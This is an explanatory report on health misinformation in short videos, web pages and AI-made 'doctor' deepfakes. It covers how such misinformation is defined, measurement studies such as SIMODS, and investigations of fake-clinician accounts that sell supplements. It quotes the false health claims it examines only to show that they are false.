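# Health Misinformation in Video, Web Pages and Deepfakes

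## What health misinformation looks like in video and on web pages

Health misinformation is any health claim that is false or misleading according to current medical evidence, whatever the speaker's intent. Much of the early research dealt with written posts. People now also see misinformation in short videos on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram and on the web pages those videos link to, and hear it from AI-generated presenters in white coats. A doctor can check a written post by comparing its words with the evidence, but in a video the misleading part may be a picture, or a harmless sentence next to a picture that changes its meaning.

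### Misinformation, disinformation and intent

Researchers use "misinformation" and related terms inconsistently. The National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025), by an expert committee in the United States, cites a review of health research that found 75 different definitions of these terms. The committee itself defines misinformation about science as information that "asserts or implies" claims inconsistent with the weight of accepted scientific evidence at the time.

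The word "implies" extends the definition to videos that mislead without anyone saying anything false. The phrase "at the time" means that a claim is judged by the evidence available when it is made. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, nobody knew whether the drug hydroxychloroquine would help patients, but within months studies had made it fairly clear that it did not. Calling the drug promising was therefore not misinformation in March 2020, but it is today.

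Accepted evidence can be wrong, and the bodies that accept it have power and biases of their own. The committee acknowledges that expert bodies can discount views that challenge them, and that dissenters may lack the platforms to respond. US advice on when to start breast screening, for example, changed over decades of debate before settling on age 40. Judgments made under the definition therefore reflect the evidence at the time and are open to revision, and checkers should be slow to call a claim misinformation when the science is still unsettled. Much of what circulates is far easier to judge. The Next Web's *AI-generated ‘doctors’ peddling fake cures on TikTok are a ‘huge danger’* opens with a supposed remedy for pain, a spoonful of Coca-Cola mixed with onion.

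SOPHE's *Combating Mis- and Dis-information in Public Health Education* (2026), a resolution of the US Society for Public Health Education, reserves the term "disinformation" for false information that people create and spread deliberately to mislead. WHO's *Addressing mpox misinformation* draws a sharper line, defining misinformation as unintentionally false and disinformation as deliberately false. Taken literally, these definitions prevent anyone from using either word without knowing what the speaker intended. The National Academies committee left intent out of its definition because intent belongs to a person, not a piece of information, and becomes very hard to establish once a post has passed through a network of people.

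Suppose a seller posts a video about a cure they know is useless, and a customer who believes it reposts it to a diabetes group, hoping to help. The seller's post is disinformation and the customer's is an honest mistake, but the video is identical, so a moderator who sees only the repost cannot tell which it is. This situation is common. False claims travel through trusted networks partly because people want to help or warn each other, according to The Conversation's *Why bad health information can seem so convincing* (2026).

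A commercial motive doesn't prove intent to deceive either, since people who sell supplements often take them themselves. Such motives are also too common to reveal much. Stocking (2026) reported in *Download My Free Guide*, written for the US polling and research organisation Pew Research Center, that 38% of posts by health and wellness influencers promote a product or service. Proof of intent usually has to come from outside the post, such as from internal messages or a series of accounts in which different "doctors" deliver the same script. Without such proof, "misinformation" is the safer word.

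### One message, five channels

A health video conveys its message through speech, on-screen text, moving images, a caption and, very often, a linked page. Researchers call these channels modalities, and they call content that uses several of them multimodal. The Next Web describes a common template for AI-made health videos, in which a polished figure lip-syncs a script that mixes plausible wellness tips, disproven myths and a product pitch. Many of the accounts that post these videos exist to sell something, sometimes through affiliate links, which earn the poster money when a visitor buys.

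The example below is invented, but it follows that template and uses a claim from real videos. The non-profit Science Feedback found AI-made presenters telling viewers that turmeric lowers high blood sugar. Metformin, shown in the picture, is a standard drug for type 2 diabetes.

| Channel | What the viewer gets | What is missing from it |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | "Most of my patients had no idea what one kitchen spice could do for their numbers." | The spice, the disease, the product |
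| On-screen text | "11.2 → 5.4 in 14 days" | What the numbers measure and what changed them |
| Picture | A woman in a white coat stirs turmeric into a glass, then shuts a box of metformin in a drawer | Any statement at all |
| Caption | "#type2diabetes. Not medical advice. Link in bio." | Any treatment |
| Linked page | Turmeric capsules that "support healthy glucose levels", with a column of five-star reviews | Any advice to stop a medicine |

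Within a second or two, a viewer infers that turmeric capsules can replace diabetes medicine. That claim is false and could put someone in hospital, but it is never stated outright. A transcript of the speech contains only a vague remark about a spice, the sales page uses the soft wording common in the supplement trade, and the disclaimer in the caption is technically accurate. To find the claim, a fact-checker has to combine these channels as the viewer did.

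There seems to be no published count of how often creators split a claim like this. There is better evidence that viewers take in several channels at once. For *Understanding how users identify health misinformation in short videos*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 47 people in China and showed them real health clips that a fact-checking service had rated true or false. One person distrusted a clip because of its AI voice-over and unclear images. Another felt that the presenter was advertising something. Others judged clips by the comments or the number of likes, which come from the audience rather than the maker and can change how a clip comes across.

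The mix of picture, sound, text and live demonstration in short videos also makes them good for honest teaching, since showing a rash is more informative than describing it. *Skin Health Information Seeking on Short Video Platforms in Indonesia* ties the appeal of short video to this mix, which lets people compare their own skin with an example on the screen.

The linked page deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the sale happens there. The promotions that Stocking counted were most often for guides and other information, so the clip may only lead viewers to a longer text. For supplements and over-the-counter medicines, the share of posts with a promotion rises to about two-thirds, according to Scripps News' *Getting health advice online?* (2026), which reported the same Pew research. These figures don't measure falsehood, but they suggest that a checker who only watches the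 video will often miss part of the message.

Web pages without video also mislead, and they can split a claim across different parts of the page, much as videos do. For example, a page may have a headline claiming a cure, an article that qualifies the claim, a box at the side selling the pills, and a line at the bottom withdrawing the claim.

### Who is speaking, and is the recording what it seems?

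People often run together three situations that call for different checks.

The oldest form of health misinformation is a real person making a false claim. The face and voice are authentic, and the speaker may be sincere. Personal stories are harder to judge because every word may be true. Someone falls ill, tries a treatment and recovers, but as The Conversation explains, this doesn't show that the treatment caused the recovery. The illness may have passed by itself, or the person may have taken several things at once. The story becomes misleading when the teller, or whoever writes the caption, concludes that the treatment works.

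Synthetic people pose a different problem, because the speaker is fake but the claim may be true or false. A synthetic clinician is an AI-made figure presented as a health professional. It may be an invented person or a deepfake, which is AI-made or AI-altered material that shows a real person saying or doing something they didn't. A synthetic clinician may give sound advice, such as to sleep more and eat vegetables, but it still deceives viewers by posing as a doctor, which lends authority to whatever it says next. The number of AI-generated health videos is therefore different from the number of false ones, although news reports tend to confuse the two.

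Real recordings can also mislead when they are used out of context. For example, a hospital doctor might have filmed advice in early 2020 about wiping down the shopping, when the consensus was that the coronavirus spread on surfaces. Evidence for spread through the air later changed that consensus. Someone who reposted the clip today beside an advertisement for disinfectant, with the date cropped out, would mislead viewers. Cutting a recording can have the same effect, for instance when an editor keeps a cancer specialist's list of side effects but drops the next sentence, about survival.

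The nearest official term, "mal-information", fits this poorly. A post on a health-information forum, *Importance of COVID-19 misinformation on social networks (3)*, quotes the Council of Europe's definition of it as genuine information that someone shares to cause harm, often by making private material public. That describes a leaked medical record better than an old clip, and applying it again requires knowing the sharer's intent.

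Medical evidence settles whether a sincere person's health story is right, but someone has to trace the account or examine the file to find out that a doctor giving good advice is computer-generated. Software that looks for signs of AI generation will correctly pass a real but old hospital clip presented as recent, so someone has to find the original and its date. All three checks are necessary when a seller combines these methods, for example by adding a cloned voice and a false claim to genuine footage of a real physician.

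### How many people get health information this way

In June 2025, Savanta polled adults in England about where they get information on staying healthy. The poll was for Healthwatch England, the national body that speaks for patients. Healthwatch England's *AI and algorithms in healthcare* (2025) reports that 18% of 3,575 men named TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. The Independent's *Many seek health advice from AI chatbots and social media* (2025) gives a figure of 21% for 3,832 women. Together, these results make up the "one in five adults" reported in headlines. Among men, 48% named the NHS website. Social media was more popular with younger men, used by 31% of those aged 18 to 24 and 13% of those aged 40 to 74.

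American figures are higher, partly because the questions are looser. Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (2026) reports that in October 2025, 36% of US adults said they get health information from social media at least sometimes, as did 52% of those under 30. Among all adults, the figure was 85% for health care providers and 60% for major health websites, so social media adds to the older sources more than it replaces them. In a May 2026 poll, the health-policy organisation KFF (2026) found that 60% of US adults use social media for health information or advice at least occasionally, 31% at least once a month and 16% every day. A year earlier, KFF found that 55% used it at least occasionally and 11% every day. Use is probably rising, but the newer poll has a margin of error of three points, so the rise could be smaller than it looks.

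None of these questions isolates video, since Instagram and TikTok also carry still pictures and text. Andreadis, Buderer and Langford (2025), in *Investigating the Association of Subjective Numeracy, Interpersonal Communication, and Perceived Discrimination*, analysed an older survey that had a question about video, which 4,543 US adults answered in 2022. In the previous twelve months, 61.5% had watched a health-related video on a social media site. The share fell with age, from 74% of adults under 35 to 29% of those aged 75 and over. College graduates and people who find medical statistics easy were more likely than others to have watched one.

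Web pages still have a large audience. In Ipsos polling reported in the Academy of Medical Sciences' *Can you spot health misinformation*, 44% of UK adults said they regularly use general internet searches for health information, but only 2% trust such searches more than any other source.

People also come across health information without looking for it. In *Why do Americans get information from health and wellness influencers* (Stocking, Widjaya and colleagues, 2026), 40% of US adults say they ever get health information from influencers or podcasts, and two-thirds of that group mostly come across it by chance. KFF found in July 2025 that even people who never use social media for health advice had seen health content there in the past month, most commonly about weight loss and diet. A survey that asks only about searching will therefore undercount the audience.

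Surveys can't establish how much of this material is false, because respondents can report only the falsehoods they recognised. *Health Misinformation* (Forrest, 2026) describes a September 2026 poll of 2,110 UK adults in which 41% had come across health information they thought was false or misleading. Of those, 61% had seen it on social media and 30% on websites or blogs. A quarter of all respondents said they had made a health decision based on such information. *Most US adults report health related engagement with social media* (HealthDay, 2026) summarises US data from 2024, in which 78% of social media users believed that health information they saw there was false or misleading, yet 22% had made health decisions based on social media content.

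Once it is clear how much of what people watch is false, it makes sense to follow a misleading video through its stages in order. Someone makes the video, perhaps with an invented doctor or patient, and usually with something to sell. Viewers then may or may not believe it. A checker has to transcribe the speech, pick out self-contained claims that can be checked from both the transcript and the linked page, and compare them with medical research. Some researchers would rather have software judge the whole video at once. Platforms, regulators and courts respond last, with labels, removals and penalties, often after most of the audience has watched.

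## How much health misinformation is carried by video

Researchers measure how much of what people watch is false by collecting posts and checking each one, so the result depends heavily on which posts they collect. SIMODS (Structural Indicators to Monitor Online Disinformation Scientifically), a large European project covering six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, has done this twice. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* gives the results of the second round, from October 2025. The project's best-known result, that about 25% of TikTok posts mislead, is easy to misread because it applies only to a particular set of posts.

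### How SIMODS counts misleading posts

The team began with about 100 search terms per language on five subjects: health, climate change, migration, national politics and the war in Ukraine. Half the terms were neutral, such as "Covid-19". The rest were ambiguous ("vaccine side effects") or typical of false claims ("climate scam"). The researchers had asked all six platforms for a random sample of posts, which would have made search terms unnecessary, but only LinkedIn supplied one. Altogether they gathered about 3.3 million posts with 18 billion views.

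Many of these had little to do with public affairs. For example, people write "Covid-19" when they only mean the year 2020. The team used a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text, to discard sports news, celebrity gossip and recipes without health claims. For TikTok and YouTube, the model worked from transcripts, so it could have discarded videos that make their point in pictures.

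From what remained, the team drew 500 posts per platform and country, or 2,000 per platform. A video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be drawn as one with 10,000, so the result is exposure-weighted and reflects what people see more than what they upload.

Professional fact-checkers then labelled each post. They counted it as misinformation if it stated or clearly implied something verifiably false or misleading that could harm the public. Other posts were credible, unverifiable (mostly opinion), abusive or "borderline", a label for posts that feed a misleading story without an outright falsehood. The fact-checkers set aside anything irrelevant, deleted or in the wrong language. Prevalence, the share of relevant posts that contain misinformation, is then:

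**prevalence = misinformation ÷ (misinformation + credible + unverifiable) × 100**

This formula leaves out borderline posts, which matters a lot for health videos. The invented turmeric video from the previous section never says that capsules can replace diabetes medicine. A fact-checker who thinks the video clearly implies this will choose "misinformation", but a more cautious colleague might choose "borderline". Counting borderline posts as misleading too raises TikTok's figure from 25% to 40.5% and YouTube's from 12% to 26%, increases far larger than any sampling error in the project.

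To check the labels, a second fact-checker labelled a fifth of the posts without seeing the first one's answers, and the two agreed on 85% of them. Many of the disagreements were over whether a post was credible or unverifiable, which doesn't affect prevalence because both kinds of post count the same way in the formula. To estimate the margin of error, the team resampled its posts 1,000 times, each time changing some labels at the rate at which the review had overturned them. The 95% confidence intervals below are the ranges that contained 95% of the results.

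### The October 2025 results

The table shows the October figures beside the rounded first-round figures from Science Feedback's *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe*. They cover all five subjects, not only health.

| Platform | March–April 2025 | October 2025 (95% interval) | AI-made share of misleading posts, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 20% | 25.0% (22.6–27.5) | 24% |
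| Facebook | 13% | 14.9% (13.2–16.8) | 7% |
| YouTube | 8.5% | 12.3% (10.6–13.9) | 19% |
| X | 11% | 10.6% (9.0–12.2) | 4.4% |
| Instagram | 8% | 7.7% (6.5–9.2) | 2.6% |
| LinkedIn | 2% | 1.0% (0.5–1.5) | None found |

Health was the largest subject, with 42.8% of all misleading posts, compared with about 23% for the war in Ukraine. The most common message in the dataset was that diet, natural products or folk remedies can treat major diseases. One such post claimed that essential oils had been proven to cure cancer. The second most common health message was that conventional medicine is unnecessary or harmful.

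Of 1,000 TikTok posts of the kind used in the formula, about 250 would be misleading. Roughly half of TikTok's misleading posts are about health, so about 125 of the 250 would be health misinformation. Fact-checkers saw AI-made pictures or video in 24% of TikTok's misleading posts, or 60 of the 250, and 57% of those 60, or about 34, would be about health. So around a quarter of the 125 misleading health posts would be visibly AI-made. The other 90 or so would come from people using a camera or ordinary editing software.

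About 80% of misleading posts on Instagram concern health, the highest proportion of any platform, but Instagram has far fewer misleading posts overall. The same calculation gives about 60 misleading health posts per 1,000 on Instagram and about 75 on Facebook, so TikTok still carries the most.

Health accounts for 42.8% of the misinformation. This is different from the share of health posts that are misleading. Calculating that share would require counting the credible and unverifiable health posts too. The 42.8% figure also comes from samples of equal size, although the platforms have very different audiences.

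Prevalence also varies widely between countries. On TikTok it was about 39% in France, 17% in Spain and no more than about 12% in Poland, so an average of "one in four" is a poor estimate for either France or Poland.

Science Feedback also found that YouTube accounts that had repeatedly posted misinformation got about 11 times as many likes, comments and shares per post, relative to their followers, as credible accounts did. On TikTok the ratio was about two. Among TikTok accounts with similar followings, the misleading ones had an advantage only in the largest group, those with more than 360,000 followers. The organisation treats such ratios as a sign that recommendation systems amplify misleading posts. That may be right, but provocative posts also attract angry comments, and the YouTube ratio falls to about five when measured by views. The high prevalence of misinformation on TikTok probably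 has more to do with how many of its popular accounts mislead. About a third of the 50 most-viewed accounts in the TikTok samples had shared at least two false or misleading posts.

### Why this is not a quarter of everything on TikTok

Someone who watches only football and cooking clips will see much less misinformation than these figures suggest, because the searches targeted contested subjects and the formula leaves out every post that the fact-checkers found irrelevant. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026) measures the formula's effect using data from the first round. The usual formula put TikTok's prevalence at 20.1%, but dividing by all the sampled posts lowered it to 11.2%. Even the lower figure covers only posts that the searches found, so the share across all of TikTok must be lower still, unless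 its other posts are just as misleading as those about vaccines and migration.

The search terms probably push the estimate up. For the ambiguous and misinformation-related half of the list, fact-checkers kept a term only if its first 20 results included a viral misleading post. This is a sensible way to find misinformation, but it gives the collection a higher share of misinformation than a random sample would have. The neutral terms offset this to some extent, but nobody knows whether a 50:50 split is the right balance.

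Amarasinghe and colleagues, who include researchers from the project, tested how much the choice of keywords could affect the estimates. They drew 500 random lists from the real keywords, with some keywords repeated and others left out. For each list, they resampled the posts those keywords had found 500 times and recalculated prevalence. TikTok's first-round interval widened from 17.9–22.6% to 12.6–25.5%, and the interval for TikTok in French widened from 37.5–48.9% to 23.0–52.9%. Disagreement between fact-checkers affected the intervals' width much less, though correcting for it raised most of the estimates slightly. The keyword test covers only TikTok, YouTube and X, because the team had no keyword records for the other platforms.

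The October intervals in the table leave out this uncertainty, so TikTok's real margin of error is several points wider than the table shows. The ranking is more reliable than the percentages, because TikTok came out highest and LinkedIn lowest under every method the researchers tried.

TikTok's rise from 20% to 25% is harder to judge. Both rounds used the same approach to searching, so a bad choice of terms should distort both in a similar way, which supports the comparison. But only TikTok and YouTube showed a clear increase, and these are the two platforms that gave the team a new way to collect data between the rounds. Some of the increase could come from better access to posts that were already there. A third round with the same access would help to show whether misinformation had really increased.

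### How fact-checkers identified AI-made posts

The October round was the first to count AI-made misinformation. Fact-checkers went back to the posts they had labelled as misinformation and judged by eye whether each contained AI-generated images or video. They left out AI-written text because it is much harder to recognise. One post they identified was a YouTube video in which "Dr. Isabela Navarro", an invented doctor in a white coat, claims that honey raises testosterone. Some studies have explored the effect in rats, but there is no solid evidence for it in humans. The video had 61,700 views and no AI label.

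Fact-checkers judging by eye can mistake a good fake for a real recording, or a heavily filtered recording of a real person for a fake. Science Feedback reports no test of how often its fact-checkers were right. Its count also treats a video with a single AI-made picture the same as one with an invented doctor, and leaves out ordinary footage with an AI voice-over. Since video generators keep improving, an undercount seems more likely than an overcount, and it will probably grow if the method stays the same.

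Only 16.5% of the AI-made misleading posts carried a visible label from the platform or the creator. Science Feedback also gives figures of 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook and 0.9% for YouTube. These are most likely shares of all the AI-made misleading posts, so that 14 of every 100 were TikTok posts with a label, because they add up to 16.7%, almost exactly the overall rate. Science Feedback describes them as the share of each platform's AI-made misinformation that had a label, but that can't be correct, since the overall rate can't be higher than all three platforms' rates. Each platform's own labelling rate would then be higher than the figure given for it, and it would be wrong to read the 0.9% as YouTube's rate.

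The position of a label affects the count as well. TikTok puts its label on the video, YouTube puts it in the description and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, puts it behind a menu. A fact-checker, like any viewer, is most likely to notice the one on the video. (Whether platforms have a legal duty to label such posts is a matter for a later section.)

In total, the AI-made misleading posts had about 34 million views, under 2% of the whole sample's 1.9 billion. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* describes fake and impersonated doctors as a rising trend. That may well be true, and investigators have traced networks of such accounts, but the SIMODS data can't show a rise because the first round didn't count AI-made posts.

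### Why other studies give other numbers

Medical researchers usually use a simpler method, searching one platform for one condition and grading the most popular results. In *Pharmacological topics of interest for young people*, Haß and Seifert (2025) searched TikTok for medicines and recreational drugs, using terms such as "birth control pill", "Viagra" and "opioids". They found misinformation in 32% of 121 popular posts in English and German.

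The reviewers applied a strict standard for misinformation. They marked down a doctor for saying that alcohol with benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, is one of the most dangerous drug interactions, because many other combinations are also very dangerous. Many doctors would accept that statement. The reviewers also counted claims that cannabidiol (CBD) oil, a cannabis extract, helps with anxiety, because the evidence doesn't establish it. Counting only claims that the evidence contradicts would have produced a lower figure from the same videos.

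How a study selects and grades videos can affect its results more than the subject does. In *Quality and Perception of Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder Content on TikTok*, Sieferle, Guidi and colleagues (2025) graded 125 of the most-liked TikTok videos about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They judged 50.4% misleading, 30.4% personal experience and 19.2% useful. They counted sweeping statements as misleading, such as that everyone with a certain habit has ADHD, and classed a personal story as misleading if it contained one. The videos averaged about 10 million views each, so the result describes the most popular ADHD videos on TikTok.

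*Child and Adolescent Mental Health Misinformation on TikTok* (Testart Aguirre, Ilies and Hudon, October 2026) covered a related subject and found misinformation in 21 of 122 videos, or 17.2% (95% interval 11.5–24.9%), a third of the previous figure. The sample came from an older collection of 1,000 videos that TikTok had recommended to newly created accounts. That collection included only videos that at least set out to educate. The study Classified deliberate disinformation and clickbait (videos made mainly to attract attention or sell something) separately, so the 17.2% may exclude some misleading sales pitches. The rate varied a lot by topic, and 11 of the 27 videos on autism contained misinformation.

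The format of the videos seems to matter too. For *An examination of the quality of kidney stone information*, Augustyn, Richards and colleagues (2025) ran the same searches on TikTok and YouTube on the same day, and the same four people rated the first 50 results from each. Seventeen of the TikTok videos (34%) contained misinformation, compared with one of the YouTube videos (2%). The TikTok videos promoted lime juice as a cure and avocado seed tea as a remedy, among other things. Health professionals, hospitals or journals posted 90% of the YouTube videos, while health professionals posted 58% of the TikTok videos.

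These results don't show that YouTube is safe. The study excluded Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos, so it largely compared long videos with short ones. Its YouTube figure is also far below the 12% that SIMODS found. Kidney stones are a less contested subject than vaccines, and hospitals have been making videos about them for years. With only 50 videos per platform, the results are also imprecise. Even if the samples had been random, a result of 34% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 22% to 48%.

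Each of these percentages describes the popular videos on one subject, judged by one team's standard, so neither a single figure nor an average of them can represent health video as a whole. The percentages are more useful to a doctor who wants to know what patients with a particular condition are likely to have seen.

A much-quoted count by Hallam, a British digital marketing agency, measured AI-generated content on TikTok rather than misinformation. Hallam analysed 1,198 videos and found AI-generated content in 40% of the most-viewed health videos and in 84% of the results for the search "health tips", The Next Web reported. The top AI-made videos averaged 2.5 million views. TikTok replied that the findings came from "a marketing agency with commercial interests" and did not accurately reflect its platform.

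Hallam's business interests are a reason to look closely at its method, but they don't make the count wrong. TikTok's other point is stronger, since people who search for "health tips" see different videos from people who scroll through their feed. Hallam also counted AI-made videos whether they were true or false, so its 40% is not a rate of misinformation. That figure and the 24% from SIMODS could both be right, because they measure different things. Hallam's is the share of popular health videos that are AI-made, and the SIMODS figure is the share of misleading posts on any of its five subjects that are AI-made.

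### Is video's share growing?

The best historical record comes from fact-checkers' archives. For *AMMEBA* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), trained raters went through 135,838 fact-checks in English and noted whether each false claim relied on an image, a video or a sound recording. About 80% of recent claims did. Images were the most common medium for years, but video overtook them in 2022 and featured in more than 60% of the claims with media by November 2023, when the data ended. Video was therefore involved in about half of all the claims that fact-checkers were examining by then.

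This is a record of what fact-checkers chose to examine, on all subjects, not only health. Dufour and colleagues think that the increase partly reflects fact-checkers adapting to video. Fact-checks about images kept growing at a similar pace while those about video rose sharply, which suggests that fact-checkers put much of their new capacity into video. But false claims in video probably increased too, since video platforms were gaining users over the same years.

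AI-made images were very rare in the same archive's fact-checks until the spring of 2023, when their number rose sharply. By October 2025, SIMODS fact-checkers were finding AI-made pictures or video in about a quarter of TikTok's misleading posts. The two projects measured different things, so nobody can calculate a growth rate from them, but the use of AI in misinformation has almost certainly increased.

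For video as a whole, the evidence after 2023 is weaker. Misinformation was more prevalent on TikTok and YouTube, the two platforms built around video, in October 2025 than in the spring, while the other four platforms changed little. That fits the idea that video is taking a larger share of misinformation, subject to the caveat about data access above. But Facebook, Instagram, X and LinkedIn also carry video, and Science Feedback doesn't report prevalence for their videos separately from their pictures and text. A rise in the share of TikTok posts that mislead is also different from a rise in the share of misinformation that is video. People could see more false health videos without either share changing, if they watched more video.

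None of these studies provides a time series for health alone, which would require counting misleading health posts in text, pictures and video by the same method every year. The closest is a pair of studies of ADHD videos on TikTok. The first graded 100 popular videos in July 2021 and found 52% misleading and 21% useful. Sieferle and colleagues followed the same method for videos uploaded between then and November 2023, and found 50.4% misleading and 19.2% useful. Although these rates barely changed, the number of TikTok videos with the ADHD hashtag grew from 2 million to more than 3 million during 2023 alone. If the rate among the most popular videos held for the rest, which neither study tested, that growth would mean roughly half a million more misleading videos in a year.

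## Synthetic clinicians and the business behind them

The SIMODS fact-checkers counted all kinds of AI-made posts, from a single generated picture to an entirely invented doctor. Other fact-checkers and journalists have investigated the fake doctors separately, usually by searching for accounts that feature them and following the links to whatever is for sale. These investigations are fairly good evidence of how people make and profit from fake doctors, though not of how common the doctors are.

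### Three kinds of synthetic clinician

Researchers, including Athni in *Classifying Physician Deepfakes* (2026), are still working out how to classify these fakes. A simple way is to sort them by how much each one takes from a real doctor.

| Kind | What the maker starts from | What is real | How a checker can expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real footage with altered speech | A recording of the doctor talking | The person, the room and the occasion | Find the original recording |
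| Real doctor in a new scene | Pictures of the doctor's face, a sample of the voice, or both | Only the face or voice | Ask the doctor |
| Invented doctor | A ready-made or newly generated face | No doctor at all | Look for the name in a medical register |

The deepfakes that change the least alter the speech in real footage. EBU Spotlight's *‘Deepfake epidemic’*, from the European Broadcasting Union, describes one of Karan Rajan, a British surgeon with 5.3 million TikTok followers. In early 2023 he gave a podcast interview about endometriosis, a condition in which tissue similar to the womb lining grows outside the womb. Two years later the same interview turned up as a paid TikTok advertisement, in which he appeared to blame most British health problems on a lack of vitamins and to recommend two moringa capsules a day. An on-screen link led to the product in TikTok's own shop. Rajan noticed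 some odd lip movements, but the posture and the purple background were his own. When he asked the advertiser to stop, it blocked him.

Software can use a doctor's likeness to generate video of a scene that was never filmed. *Artificial Intelligence Physician Avatars for Patient Education* describes systems that put one person's face on another's body or make a still photograph move and talk. Medical Economics (2026) reports that scammers have also impersonated doctors without any video, using synthetic voices in phone calls. The same technology has honest uses. For example, a hospital could clone one of its own doctors, with permission, to explain an operation in several languages.

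Outsiders often can't tell whether a fake video is altered footage or a newly generated scene. In one fake that fact-checkers found, the orthopaedic surgeon Paul Zalzal wears a cap with the logo of the podcast he co-hosts. Someone may have altered an episode of the podcast or generated a new scene that copied the cap.

An invented doctor can be made without copying a real doctor's face or voice. The security company ESET traced one "gynaecologist", supposedly with 13 years of experience, to the library of ready-made presenters in a commercial video app. The makers can be careless, as with a Facebook account that was named "Dra Barbara" but had a profile picture labelled "Dr K. Smith". Other fakes combine real and invented elements, such as a genuine doctor's name with an invented face. A search of the medical register would then seem to confirm that the fake doctor is real.

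Doctors who speak in public are the easiest to copy. *Revealed* (2025), from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, calls guests on popular health podcasts "obvious targets" and names three American academics whom TikTok accounts had faked: a urologist, a stress specialist and a research psychologist. A podcast provides a long recording with clear sound and a well-lit face, and it already looks like an expert giving advice.

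Impersonating a well-known doctor gives a seller a trusted name, but the doctor can warn followers about the fake, as Rajan did. An obscure professor with one recorded conference talk may never find out about it. Some fakes use the television doctor Michael Mosley, who died in 2024 and so cannot dispute them.

### The "thermometer leg" videos

On 11 August 2025, a colleague at the University of Liverpool emailed Professor David Taylor-Robinson, a children's public health doctor who studies inequality, to ask whether he knew he was on TikTok. He didn't, and he doesn't have an account.

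The video used genuine footage of a talk he had given on the north-south health divide at a Public Health England conference. Someone had changed the speech so that he appeared to explain "thermometer leg", supposedly a symptom of menopause in which a woman who gets too hot at night sticks one leg out from under the blanket. Night sweats are a common symptom of menopause, so many viewers would have recognised the description even though the term was invented, and one commented, "OMG that's so me." Other videos reused footage of his appearance before a parliamentary committee that May.

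At the end, the fake professor recommended a "natural probiotic" from Wellness Nest, an American supplement company, and directed viewers to a link in the account's profile. He said that women he worked with often slept better and had fewer hot flushes within weeks. Probiotics are live microbes, but he described this one as ten plant extracts, including turmeric and black cohosh. Full Fact established that the real professor had never made the health claims in the videos, but it didn't check whether the claims were true.

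Getting the videos removed took more than six weeks. The university reported them first, and TikTok replied that it had found no violations. Taylor-Robinson and his children then reported them too. A couple of days later TikTok agreed that the videos broke its rules, but it only restricted their visibility and stopped recommending them. Full Fact learned of the case from the Health Foundation, a charity that helps to fund it, and wrote to TikTok on 24 September. TikTok then banned the account permanently. By then the thermometer leg video had more than 365,000 views, 7,691 likes and 459 comments. TikTok blamed a moderation error for the delay.

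The account had also posted eight videos of Duncan Selbie, the former chief executive of Public Health England, apparently taken from the same conference. He called the imitation "amazing" and the content "total nonsense". Another video seems to be a crude fake of Natalia Zubarevich, a Russian economist, discussing menopause in a mixture of British and American accents. Whoever ran the account evidently wanted footage of people who looked like experts and cared less about who they were.

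Wellness Nest told Full Fact that the accounts were "100% unaffiliated" with it. In an earlier statement, the company said it had never used AI-generated content and forbids exaggerated claims, but that a small team can't monitor affiliates around the world. Wellness Nest pays affiliates commission, and some links on accounts with deepfakes contained what looked like referral codes, which sellers use to identify whom to pay.

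Even if Wellness Nest didn't run the accounts, as it says, it may have paid commission to the people who did. The company didn't answer when Full Fact asked whether the links belonged to its affiliate programme, whether they had led to any sales, and whether it had ever dropped an affiliate for posting deepfakes.

### How many accounts investigators have found

Science Feedback's *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* identifies 18 English-language TikTok accounts with AI-made doctors. Researchers found them within a few hours by searching the app for "doctor advice" and following its suggestions for similar accounts. Most of the 18 had several hundred thousand followers, and two videos from one account had more than 14 million views. TikTok removed the accounts that broke its impersonation rule after Science Feedback reported them.

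The search shows that such accounts were easy to find, but not that they were common. Suggested accounts resemble the ones a person has just looked at, so this method leads from one fake doctor to the next and skips the real ones. The videos also did not all get the same scrutiny. Science Feedback ran the videos it selected through detection software, which generally rated the speech as likely to be AI-made. Science Feedback also recognised some of the doctors.

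*From Doctors to Healers* (2026), by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, covers Facebook on a much larger scale. It identifies 232 accounts that publish AI-made health advice in English and Spanish, with a combined 81.5 million followers. That total counts people once for each account they follow, so the number of individual followers is lower.

Maldita.es counts fake doctors in two ways. It found that 84 of the 232 accounts (36.2%) publish videos with AI-made characters posing as doctors, and that 37 accounts pose as doctors themselves, with a white coat or stethoscope in the profile picture and often "Dr" in the name. A page that calls itself a folk healer but shows a doctor in its videos would count only toward the 84. Maldita.es doesn't say how far the groups overlap. If all 37 also publish doctor videos, another 47 accounts use doctor characters without claiming to be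 doctors. The total of 81.5 million followers also covers accounts with grandparents, healers and other characters, so it can't be used as the number of followers of fake doctors.

Of the 37 accounts, 29 were in Spanish. All 29 had published misinformation about illnesses, and 12 had published unsupported claims about cancer. In one video, "Dr Alejandro Gómez" tells viewers that four fruits starve cancer cells, which no fruit is known to do. A hidden watermark showed that the video came from Google's AI tools.

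The Russian news report *У вашего доктора может не быть ни диплома, ни тела* (Antipov, 2026) cites a count of 1,046 YouTube channels with virtual doctors and about 1.84 billion total views. That would average almost 1.8 million views per channel, although a few very popular channels could account for most of the views.

Similar accounts exist in many languages. ESET found more than 20 in a Latin American campaign on TikTok and Instagram. Science Feedback found French YouTube channels that impersonate doctors, some of them apparently aimed at elderly viewers. In Poland, Pravda Association's *Fake Doctors* (2026) describes a network of fake doctors in several countries that sells shilajit, a tarry substance from the Himalayas with no proven medical use. Complaints from Polish journalists and influencers got one profile taken down, but others remained active. Wellness Nest also sells shilajit,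 but so do many other companies, so this is weak evidence that it has the same owner as the network.

In the United States, the advertisements mostly target middle-aged and older women, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in 星島日報's *AI假醫師攻占社群平台 推銷保健品誤導消費者* (2026). The Taylor-Robinson videos fit that pattern. Menopause affects a very large group of customers, and its symptoms come and go, so a woman may well feel better after taking a supplement that does nothing.

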